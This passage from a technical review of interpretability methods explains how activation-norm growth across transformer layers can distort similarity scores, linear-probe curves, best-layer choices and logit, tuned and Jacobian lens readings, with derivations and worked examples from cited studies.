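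Even the result of deleting a layer depends on the task, the texts used and the amount of retraining. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites recent work on Llama and Qwen in which the layers that looked redundant changed substantially with the objective used to identify them.

### The best match over many layers

The number of layers can also distort similarity scores between different models. It is often unclear which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so many studies compare all pairs and report the highest score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this favours deep models. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the scores for unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above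 the average with 1,024 pairs and 3.7 with 6,400. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of pairs.

Greater model width can also inflate CKA. For unrelated activations with d equally important dimensions and n inputs, the expected CKA is roughly d/n instead of 0. In synthetic tests by Gahtan and colleagues, pairs of unrelated random layers with 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 inputs scored 0.093 on average. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, which doesn't depend on the model's width.

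To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one text is paired with the other model's activation for a different text. They recalculate the score for many shuffles, each time repeating the search for the best pair of layers if the original study made one. The calibrated score is 0 if the real score doesn't exceed a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and a perfect match still scores 1.

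They applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. After calibration, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, but agreement about the exact distances between them did not.

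For comparing neighbouring layers within one model, the relevant baseline is the score that unrelated writes of the measured sizes would produce. Shuffling instead gives the score expected from unrelated activations. Neighbouring layers would easily exceed that score whatever the later layer does, because they share nearly all of their sum.

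## Case: what linear probes find at each layer

Similarity scores compare whole activations, so they can't show at which layer a particular piece of information becomes available. Researchers usually use linear probes to find that layer. The accuracy of a well-trained probe depends little on the size of the activations. But size can affect how a probe trains, and it largely determines a related measurement, how much noise the probe can tolerate.

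### How a probe curve is made

To make a probe curve for sentiment, for example, a researcher runs labelled film reviews through a model and saves one activation vector per review at each layer, usually the last token's vector or an average over tokens. For each layer, the researcher trains a separate linear classifier on some of the reviews. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of w · h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned. The curve plots accuracy on the remaining reviews against layer. For a numerical property, such as year of birth, researchers use linear regression instead.

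Because each layer has its own probe, the probe's weights can in principle make up for any overall change in the scale of the activations. But many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, and others are trained for a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate. Both choices affect probes on large and small activations differently.

### A fixed penalty across layers

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength λ to the squared error:

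Σ (w · hₜ + b − fₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here fₜ is the value to predict for example t. Now multiply all the activations by s, and let v = s · w. Then w · (s hₜ) = v · hₜ and ‖w‖² = ‖v‖² / s², so the objective becomes

Σ (v · hₜ + b − fₜ)² + (λ / s²)‖v‖²

This is ridge regression on the original activations with the penalty divided by s². In Llama 3.1 8B, where the norm grows 8.8 times between layers 4 and 28, the same λ would therefore give a penalty about 77 times weaker at layer 28 than at layer 4. The same substitution works for logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, because its error term also depends on the weights only through w · h + b.

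The penalty doesn't shrink all directions equally. For a principal component with variance σ², Emneby and colleagues show that the ridge weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between that component and the target, and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight would be c / σ², so the penalty keeps a fraction σ² / (σ² + λ/n) of it. With λ/n = 1, a component with variance 1 keeps half its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. If another layer holds the same information at eight times the size, the two variances are 64 and 0.64, and the components keep 98% and 39%. The probe at the smaller layer almost ignores the weaker component, while the probe at the larger layer makes considerable use of it.

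If the weak component contains real information about the target, this makes the larger layer look better than the smaller one. If the component contains only noise, the probe at the larger layer is more likely to overfit. Emneby and colleagues calculate that sampling error alone gives an unrelated component a typical unpenalised weight of σ_f / (σ√n), where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. This accidental weight is larger for components with smaller variance.

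Of two linear probes for people's birth years fitted at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the one that fitted the data better was worse at changing the model's output. Over the 8,000 prompts used for fitting, the unpenalised probe had a mean squared error of 0.07, against 0.25 for a ridge probe with λ = 10,000. Replacing one person's value along the ridge probe's direction with another's cut the squared error between the model's predicted decade of birth and the second person's decade by about half. The same replacement along the unpenalised probe's direction left that error unchanged.

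The penalty thus affects both the direction a probe finds and its accuracy. Emneby and colleagues compared penalties at a single layer, but the ridge derivation extends the point to comparisons across layers. If the same λ is used for the whole model, probes on early layers may behave like ridge probes and those on late layers more like unpenalised probes.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for making generated text safer, chooses a layer by training logistic regressions on unscaled activations, with the same penalty at every candidate layer. It picks layer 20 in a Qwen model, 14 in a Llama model and 34 in InternLM. *TRACE* also repeats the Qwen and Llama probes with other random seeds and a limit on text length. The chosen layers scored within 0.25 percentage points of the best, so they are good enough for the method's purpose. The repeat runs did not vary the penalty or the scale of the activations,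 so they can't show whether either affected the ranking.

### A fixed learning rate

Removing the penalty doesn't remove the problem if training stops before the probe has reached its best solution. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step subtracts η times the gradient from w. With activations s times larger, and v = s · w as before, the step becomes

v ← v − η s² · (gradient with respect to v)

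A factor of eight in size therefore acts like a learning rate 64 times higher for the weights. Adam, the most common optimiser for probes, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This cancels one factor of eight, so the effective learning rate is about eight times higher. After the same number of steps, the probe at the layer with small activations may still be improving when the other has finished, or the probe at the layer with large activations may be unstable because its steps are too large.

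Theodoridis and colleagues note that most earlier work trains probes on raw activations. They standardised the activations, and for each probe they tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best accuracy on separate validation images. Choosing the rate separately for each probe removes much of the advantage a layer could get from suiting one learning rate.

### Accuracy with and without the norm

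These derivations show how activation size could distort a probe curve, but not how much it does in practice. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Aparin and Gaintseva, has the broadest direct test. They trained three kinds of linear probe on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One kind received the raw activation, another the activation scaled to unit length, and the third only the norm. Of the four datasets, one covered truthfulness, one toxicity and two sentiment. The results for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, are typical.

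| Model | Raw | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 88.9% | 88.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. The raw probe was better in 13 cases, the unit-length probe in 10, and they tied in 5. Norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. In Aparin and Gaintseva's plots of accuracy against layer, the raw and unit-length curves nearly overlap, so growth in norm does not create the shape of the curve for these concepts.

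Comparing probes on raw and unit-length activations is a less demanding test for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma-2-9B. At three-quarters of the depth, the norm of the last prompt token's activation varied between texts by only 4–15% of its mean in Llama and Qwen. Scaling each activation to unit length is then almost the same as dividing the whole layer by one number, which an ideal probe can undo. In Gemma-2-9B the norm varied by 17–88%, depending on the type of text, so the scaling changed the arrangement of the activations. Three of the four largest gaps in favour of raw activations are in Gemma, but even these are below one point.

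Structural probes, which reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from distances between word vectors, gave a similar result in GPT-2. Vigneaux and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 26 points where the residual stream changes, once on the raw stream and once on the output of LayerNorm. They scored each probe by the share of the tree's edges it recovered.

The best raw probe recovered 77.55% of the edges, at checkpoint 16, just after attention in the eighth layer. The best normalised probe recovered 77.41%, at checkpoint 15, the end of the seventh. On average, normalisation lowered the score by half a percentage point. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest checkpoints, where the norm of the stream grows sharply. The peak is therefore in roughly the same place with or without normalisation, but the decline after it may be partly due to scale.

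The shift in the peak is too small to interpret. The peak's two heights differ by 0.14 points, or about 47 of the 33,686 edges in the evaluation set, while the standard error of each score would be about 0.23 points even if all the edges were independent. Vigneaux and colleagues also trained only one probe per checkpoint, so another training run could well move the peak by more than normalisation did.

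### One classifier for several layers

Differences in activation size between layers matter more when a single classifier combines several layers, because its weights then have to compensate for them. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used this design to locate grammatical and semantic information. Its probe took a weighted average of all the layers, with the weights learned during training. The paper then estimated where the information was by calculating the average layer number under these weights, called the centre of gravity.

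Suppose layers 0 and 12 contain equally useful information, but the activations at layer 12 are ten times longer. The layers then need weights of 0.91 and 0.09 to contribute equally, which puts the centre of gravity at about 1.1 instead of 6. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) identified this problem in XLNet, whose embedding layer has far smaller norms than its other layers. A 2020 study had found large weights on that layer and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on it to link expressions that refer to the same thing. The small norms alone could explain those weights. BERT's norms are about equal at all layers, so this problem doesn't undermine the original result for BERT.

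*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) detects harmful prompts by projecting each layer's activation onto a direction associated with harmfulness and giving the series of projections to a small classifier. Scaling both the activations and the directions to unit length raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.5 to 86.3 in a Llama model, from 84.0 to 86.3 in Mistral and from 87.5 to 89.3 in OLMo-2. These gains are larger than any difference that unit-length scaling made to the single-layer probes of Aparin and Gaintseva, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

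### Noise tolerance in OLMo-2 1B

Accuracy can also be uninformative because every layer scores about the same. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". After the language model had trained for 4,000 steps, average accuracy over its 16 layers was about 94%, and it hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps. To find differences that accuracy missed, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise each probe could tolerate.

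The probe trains on clean activations. The test then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The critical noise is the smallest σ on a fixed grid at which accuracy drops below 60%, where guessing gives 50%:

σ* = min {σ in the grid : accuracy on h + ε < 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Late layers seemed far more robust than early ones.

| Training step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Late divided by early |
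|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 14.7 |
| 20,000 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 | 8.5 |
| 36,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

However, the RMS of the activations also grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical coordinate in an early layer, but about the same size as one in a late layer. This noise shifts the probe's score, w · h + b, by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If a layer's activations are s times larger, an equivalent probe has weights s times smaller, so it can tolerate s times more noise. Growth in activation size alone could therefore produce the whole pattern.

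Reblitz-Richardson tested this by scaling each layer to an RMS of 1, retraining the probes and adding noise on the new scale. The ratio of critical noise in late layers to that in early layers fell to about 2, with a range of 1.8 to 3.1 over training. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, critical noise no longer rose from early to middle to late layers. Most of the apparent gain in robustness with depth was therefore due to scale.

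Rescaling also removed a downward trend over training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 on the raw scale, which could be a sign that the model's encoding was becoming more fragile. On the rescaled activations, it rose from 13.8 to 15.0.

### The remaining factor of two

Reblitz-Richardson doesn't interpret the remaining ratio as a real difference in robustness, because two layers with the same RMS can still have very different covariances. For example, two layers could each have 100 coordinates, a mean of zero and an RMS of 1. In the first, every direction has a variance of 1. In the second, one direction has a variance of 99 and the other 99 have 0.01 each. If two classes differ by two standard deviations along one of those 99 directions, the gap between them is 2 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. The same noise therefore makes the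 classes much harder to separate in the second layer, although they were equally well separated before the noise was added. A large shared mean has a similar effect, because it raises the RMS without moving the classes apart.

A better test would add noise to each layer in proportion to its variance in each direction. Reblitz-Richardson suggests this test but did not run it. It would need more text than the probes used, because the dataset's 240 pairs, or 480 sentences, are far too few to estimate the covariance of activations with 2,048 coordinates.

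The test method may also account for part of the ratio. Neighbouring values on the noise grid differ by a factor of about three, so a ratio of 2 is smaller than one step and appears only after averaging over layers and noise samples. Retraining may also contribute, because the probes used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for 50 passes through the data at every layer, and the same settings act differently on rescaled activations. If the reported RMS values apply at step 36,000, dividing the raw critical noise by them gives about 11 for early layers and 10 for late ones, so the late layers have no advantage.

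The original grid stopped at σ = 10, and any probe still above 60% accuracy there received a value of 10. This limit hid much of the confound. On a grid that extends to 100, the late layers of the 1B model average 44 at step 10,000. Results for OLMo-3 7B still have the old limit. Its late layers are at exactly 10.0 and its early layers at 2.0, so the true late-to-early ratio could be much higher than 5, and no rescaled version is available to show how much of it comes from activation size.

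Activation size can also distort comparisons between different models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B on three kinds of text, and probes on the three versions had nearly the same accuracy, 74–75%. The version trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated the least noise, but its activations were also about 10% smaller on average. Rescaling for activation size, with an exact formula in place of the grid, removed about two-thirds of the raw gap but left the order of the three versions unchanged. The paper's general advice to use raw noise levels within a layer is therefore safe only if the models have activations of the same size.

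### Standardised inputs and scaled penalties

The most common remedy is to standardise the activations separately at each layer, so that the penalty and the learning rate have roughly the same effect at every depth. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses standardised activations and one fixed penalty for twelve layers of each model it examines. The means and standard deviations should come only from the training examples, as in the work of Theodoridis and colleagues, so that no information about the test examples reaches the probe.

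However, standardisation also amplifies coordinates that barely vary, even if they contain mostly noise. This matters especially if the researcher later uses the probe's direction in the original activations. To convert the direction back, the researcher divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which enlarges the weights of coordinates that barely vary.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a case where this made the direction nearly useless. In a version of Mamba-130M fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the converted direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it barely affected the model, but that was little evidence about whether the model used the information. A probe can therefore give a fair measure of accuracy at each layer and still give a poor direction for an intervention.

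Scaling the penalty instead leaves the relative sizes of coordinates alone. From the ridge derivation, a layer with RMS s needs a penalty of

λ = c · s²

with the same c for the whole model. This is equivalent to dividing each layer by its RMS and using the penalty c throughout. A researcher can also choose the penalty separately for each layer on validation data, but the range of penalties to try must be wide enough. If activations grow eightfold, the best λ moves by a factor of 64, and a grid that covers only one power of ten would suit some layers and not others.

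None of these methods helps if the vectors come from different places in the model. Jiang points out that the standard software for GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind Pythia, returns the residual stream before each layer and then, as its final entry, the stream after the final normalisation. The last point on a probe curve can jump because it comes from a different kind of vector. Saving the last layer's output before the final normalisation avoids this.

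### How exact a best layer can be

Many papers report the layer with the highest probe accuracy and then use that layer for monitoring or intervention. The difference in accuracy between that layer and its neighbours is often smaller than the effects of normalisation, random seeds or the selection procedure. *Character Information in Language Models* measured the effect of selection by choosing the best layer on some of the data, testing it on the rest, and comparing the result with the highest accuracy at any layer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds each. The table lists both papers' results alongside those of the earlier studies.

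| Source of variation | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw or unit-length activations (*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*) | Up to 0.9 |
| Raw stream or LayerNorm output (Vigneaux and colleagues) | 0.5 on average, above 1.5 at the deepest checkpoints |
| Picking the highest point on the curve (*Character Information in Language Models*) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Ten training runs (Theodoridis and colleagues) | Standard deviation of 2 on average, at most 9 |
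| Three training seeds (*Encoded but Not Decoded*) | Standard deviation of up to 6.4 |

Small test sets probably explain part of the last row. Every score in *Encoded but Not Decoded* is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that the test set has 48 items and that each one changes accuracy by about two points. The three seeds for one version of Gemma 4 gave 60%, 48% and 63%, so a gap of a few points between two layers would not be evidence of a real difference.

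*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports how accurately a probe predicts, from different layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, which of two kinds of response the model will give. The accuracy, adjusted for class sizes, is 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The rise before layer 36 is much larger than the effects in the table, so it is strong enough to support a claim that these layers differ. The peak of 0.866 is too close to the scores of the other layers between 36 and 76 to support a claim that one layer is best.

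In a control experiment from the same paper, an identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which never produced the responses, reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others. The probe at layer 20 of the large model reached 0.74, which is hardly better. Probes at nearly every layer of the large model beat one trained on shuffled labels, but only the later layers clearly contain more information than a small model could extract from the prompt.

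When several layers tie for the highest probe accuracy, the choice of best layer is arbitrary. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested, and every architecture had two to four consecutive layers with 100% probe accuracy. In a four-layer Mamba, the analysis selected layer 2 for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12–14% of the model's accuracy above chance at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging over seeds made the models appear to differ only because the analysis had picked different layers.

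Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but normalisation alone can change scores by that much, so the selected layer may still move. To detect false statements by language models, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) averages the predictions of probes from the top five layers. It found that the best layer varied with the model and dataset, but that the top five usually formed a continuous band, such as layers 16 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. Reporting such a band also describes most probe curves more accurately than naming a single peak.

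## Case: reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens decodes every layer with the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, whereas a trained probe learns a separate decoder for each layer. This gives a next-token prediction at every layer, and researchers plot these predictions to find where the model settles on a word. The final normalisation cancels the growth in activation norm, but it does not undo the dilution of early layers' writes by later ones, so the norm still affects the plotted curve.

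### How the logit lens works

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2 XL. The model's residual stream has 1,600 coordinates, and its output matrix holds a vector wᵥ of the same size for each token v in a vocabulary of 50,257. To decode the stream h after some layer, the researcher normalises it and takes the dot product with each token's output vector. This gives a score for every token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

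zᵥ = wᵥ · Norm(h)

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(z), summed over the vocabulary

The prediction read from the stream after the last layer is the model's real prediction. At an earlier layer of a Pre-LN model, it is the prediction the model would make if every later sublayer output zero, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains. Post-LN models need a different version of this method, because their later normalisation steps change the stream even when the sublayers output zero. For a Post-LN chess network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) sets the later sublayer outputs to zero but keeps those normalisation steps.

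In GPT-2 XL, early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A fairly good guess appeared around the middle, and later layers refined it. The decoded stream looked more like the final prediction than the input token after just the first layer, which suggested that the model discards its input at once. An addendum to the post weakened this conclusion because input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. How long the input seems to last therefore depends heavily on the model.

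### Differences that the final normalisation leaves in place

Removing differences in the residual stream's overall length does not correct for a change of basis between layers. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that rotates its stream at every layer but otherwise performs the same computation as GPT-2. The logit lens would produce nonsense at this model's middle layers, even though they would contain the same information as GPT-2's. Residual connections make such rotations less likely but do not rule them out.

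The mean direction shared by a layer's activations also still affects the predictions. If the mean activation at layer 10 adds 3 to the logit of "the", then "the" becomes about 20 times more likely relative to other tokens in every context.

Outlier dimensions shrink all the other coordinates during normalisation, because they raise the RMS that each coordinate is divided by. Suppose a vector has 1,600 coordinates, including one outlier with the value 200, and the rest of the vector has a norm of 50. The outlier raises the RMS from 1.25 to 5.15, so every other coordinate comes out about four times smaller.

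Finally, training fits the gains of the final normalisation to the last layer. A small gain may suppress an outlier there, but at layer 10 it suppresses a coordinate that may be ordinary and leaves that layer's own outliers in place. The original logit lens plots left out the gains, whereas the definition that Belrose and colleagues use includes them, so two papers can report different "logit lens" curves for the same model.

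### A fixed component in a growing stream

Suppose an early layer of a 1,600-dimensional model writes a component of length 5 along the output direction of "Paris", and no later layer changes it. When the residual stream has a norm of 50, its RMS is 50 / √1600 = 1.25, so the normalised component is 5 / 1.25 = 4. When the norm has grown to 250, the RMS is 6.25 and the normalised component is 0.8.

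If the output vector has length 1 and the gains are 1, these values are the logits. A logit of 4 makes "Paris" 55 times as likely as a token with a logit of 0, while a logit of 0.8 makes it 2.2 times as likely. The curve declines steeply because of the dilution of early writes described earlier. No layer erased anything, but a reader could mistake the decline for later layers suppressing "Paris".

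The lens accurately shows the prediction at the later layer, since a model that stopped there would favour "Paris" only weakly. But the decline in the logit doesn't show that a layer removed information, because the logit also falls when the rest of the activation grows. Plotting the unnormalised product w · h next to the logit helps to distinguish these two causes. The product stays at 5 in this example, but would fall if a layer added a vector pointing away from "Paris".

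Ranks are less sensitive to the norm than probabilities, because the normalisation divides all the logits at one position by the same number. "Paris" keeps its rank unless another token's logit passes its own. If the component for "London" grows from 2 to 20 over the same layers, its logit rises from 1.6 to 3.2 and it overtakes "Paris". This change in rank reflects what the layers wrote, not just a change in the norm.

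### Splitting the final score among layers

Direct logit attribution uses the same output vectors to estimate how much each layer contributed to the final prediction. Because the final stream is a running sum, the logit of a token is a sum too, with one term for each write u₁, u₂ and so on:

zᵥ = Σ (wᵥ · uₗ) / s, where s is the RMS of the final stream

Here wᵥ includes the gains, and the embedding counts as the first write. Every write is divided by the same s, which is computed at the end of the model. Dividing each write instead by the RMS of the stream at its own layer gives early layers much more credit.

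Suppose the last layer in the example adds a component of length 10 along "Paris" while the norm stays at about 250. The final logit is then 15 / 6.25 = 2.4. The table shows three ways to split this logit among the layers. The last one subtracts each layer's logit-lens reading from the next layer's reading.

| Method | Early layer | Layers in between | Last layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scale | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
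| Each layer's own scale | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Differences between lens readings | 4 | −3.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The last layer contributes twice as much as the early one when both are computed with the final scale. With each layer's own scale, the early layer contributes 2.5 times as much as the last, and the parts no longer add up to the final logit. The differences add up to the final logit, but they attribute −3.2 to the layers in between for writes that had nothing to do with "Paris". The final scale is the right choice for determining which layers produced the final score. The other two methods describe how strongly the stream pointed towards "Paris" along the way.

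Even attribution that uses the final scale doesn't measure the effect of removing a component, because removal changes the scale. Suppose one layer's write has length 150 and is at right angles both to the rest of the stream and to the output direction of "Paris". Its attributed contribution is 0. But removing it would reduce the norm from 250 to 200 and the RMS from 6.25 to 5, which would raise the logit of "Paris" from 2.4 to 3. The write therefore lowers the logit by 0.6.

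### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens favours certain tokens regardless of context. They averaged its predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

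"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" attributes part of the logit lens's unreliability to replacing later layers' writes to the residual stream with zeros. If the average of those writes is far from zero, the last layers may depend on it as a constant, and omitting it gives the output matrix a stream unlike those it normally receives. The covariance of the activations also changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. With these removed, the covariance still drifts smoothly from layer to layer, even in a comparison that controls for growth in norm.

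The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The constant b can supply the average of what the later layers would have added, and the matrix A can convert one layer's basis to another's. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity in all the model families tested. A translator trained on one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers. Transfer was worse between layers whose covariances differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78).

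With the constant added, the length of h no longer cancels. If typical vectors at a layer have norm 50 after multiplication by A, a constant of norm 20 is 40% as long as a typical vector, but only 4% as long as a vector ten times longer. The correction therefore suits typical tokens but has little effect at position 0.

A more basic concern is that the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, whatever information it uses. If a middle layer represents Texas when the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a translator could learn to output "Austin" from it, because the two often appear together in the training text. The curve would then show the answer before the model had computed it.

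### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the output instead of that step. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which they fit to the effects of small changes in the activation instead of to the model's predictions.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the stream at layer l and position t changes the final stream at position t′, which can be the same position or a later one. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

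Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(Jₗh))

Here W is the output matrix, and setting Jₗ to the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gave interpretable words where the logit lens did not, although its output was mostly noise in the first third of the model. Even with averages over as few as 10 prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate steps better than both older lenses.

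The Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, so it shows words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, not necessarily the next token. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at increasing depth, and switched to the next token of the sentence only in the final layers. A curve for the next token under this lens can therefore rise late because the middle layers hold other content.

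Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the directions that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens assign to the same word in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Over 203 words, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Both directions affect the model's output, but which works better depends on where it is applied. The logit-lens direction could make the last token predict a different capital city from layer 7 onward, while the Jacobian direction could do so only from layer 28. When used to replace the country named earlier in the prompt, the Jacobian direction changed the answer in 73% of cases at layer 20, compared with 2% for the logit-lens direction.

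Averaging over contexts relies on a word having similar effects wherever it occurs. This seems to hold for names. At a country's own token, the Jacobian lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 on. Ordinary words in the antonym and translation tests ranked only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower, so a word may become readable late just because it is ambiguous.

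Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term, so the length of h cancels again. A shared mean can still favour the same words in every context. Long vectors can also distort the fit, because later sublayers respond less to a small change in a long vector than in a short one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they act as attention sinks with unusual statistics. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens, so the effect is probably small in Claude.

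| Lens | Vector it decodes | Fitted to | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | Nothing | All layers use the last layer's directions |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | The model's final predictions | Whatever predicts the output reflects what the layer has computed |
| Jacobian lens | Jₗh | Average effects of small changes | A direction has similar effects in most contexts |

A refinement called the J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of activations and combines the averages with fitted weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the weights come from labelled tasks with known intermediate steps. This reduces noise but brings back some of the dependence on a training target that the Jacobian lens was meant to avoid. All these lenses work mainly with single tokens, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this limit for the Jacobian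 lens too.

### Published curves under a second lens

Researchers still draw conclusions about depth from the logit lens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. Across all six, the share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

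These figures are directly useful for stopping a model early and decoding with its own output matrix. They are weaker evidence about when the model has determined the next token. If the basis keeps changing until near the end, the token settles late under the logit lens even when the information was complete much earlier. The gap between Llama and gpt-oss could partly reflect how well the lens fits each model.

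Repeating the measurement with a second lens tests for this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did so for five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to predict D. With the logit lens, predictions converged later for rare tokens than for very common ones. The researchers then trained tuned lenses and measured the gap again, as a fraction of each model's depth.

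| Model | Gap with logit lens | Gap with tuned lens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.151 | 0.152 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.111 | 0.138 | 1.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.76 |

Rare tokens settle later than common ones in all five models under both lenses, and the models rank in the same order by the size of this gap whichever lens is used. The size of the gap is less certain, since changing the lens shrinks it by up to 27% or enlarges it by 25%. Makou and colleagues trained the tuned lenses on sequences of random tokens, which differ from the copying task, and this may have affected the lenses' calibration.

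Agreement between these two lenses can't rule out every confound, because both use the same final normalisation and output matrix. For example, if rare tokens had shorter output vectors, the activation would need a larger component along those vectors for a rare token to become the top prediction under either lens. There was no significant relation between embedding norm and convergence depth, but the sample was small.

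The choice of lens can change specific conclusions even when the accuracy curve keeps its general shape. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each layer's top prediction is correct in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly in the early layers and faster later, and ends at 39.0%. But at layer 6 it is 10.8% with the logit lens and 19.0% with the tuned lens. The model reaches a quarter of its final accuracy at layer 6 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens. The last two layers appear to add 9.5 points with the logit lens and 4.1 with the tuned lens. Some of the tuned lens's early advantage may come from the lens doing some of the later layers' computation itself, in which case the true accuracy lies somewhere between the two measurements.

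*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, also repeated a layer-wise analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant effect. This check was modest because it used one random seed and only a few depths.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

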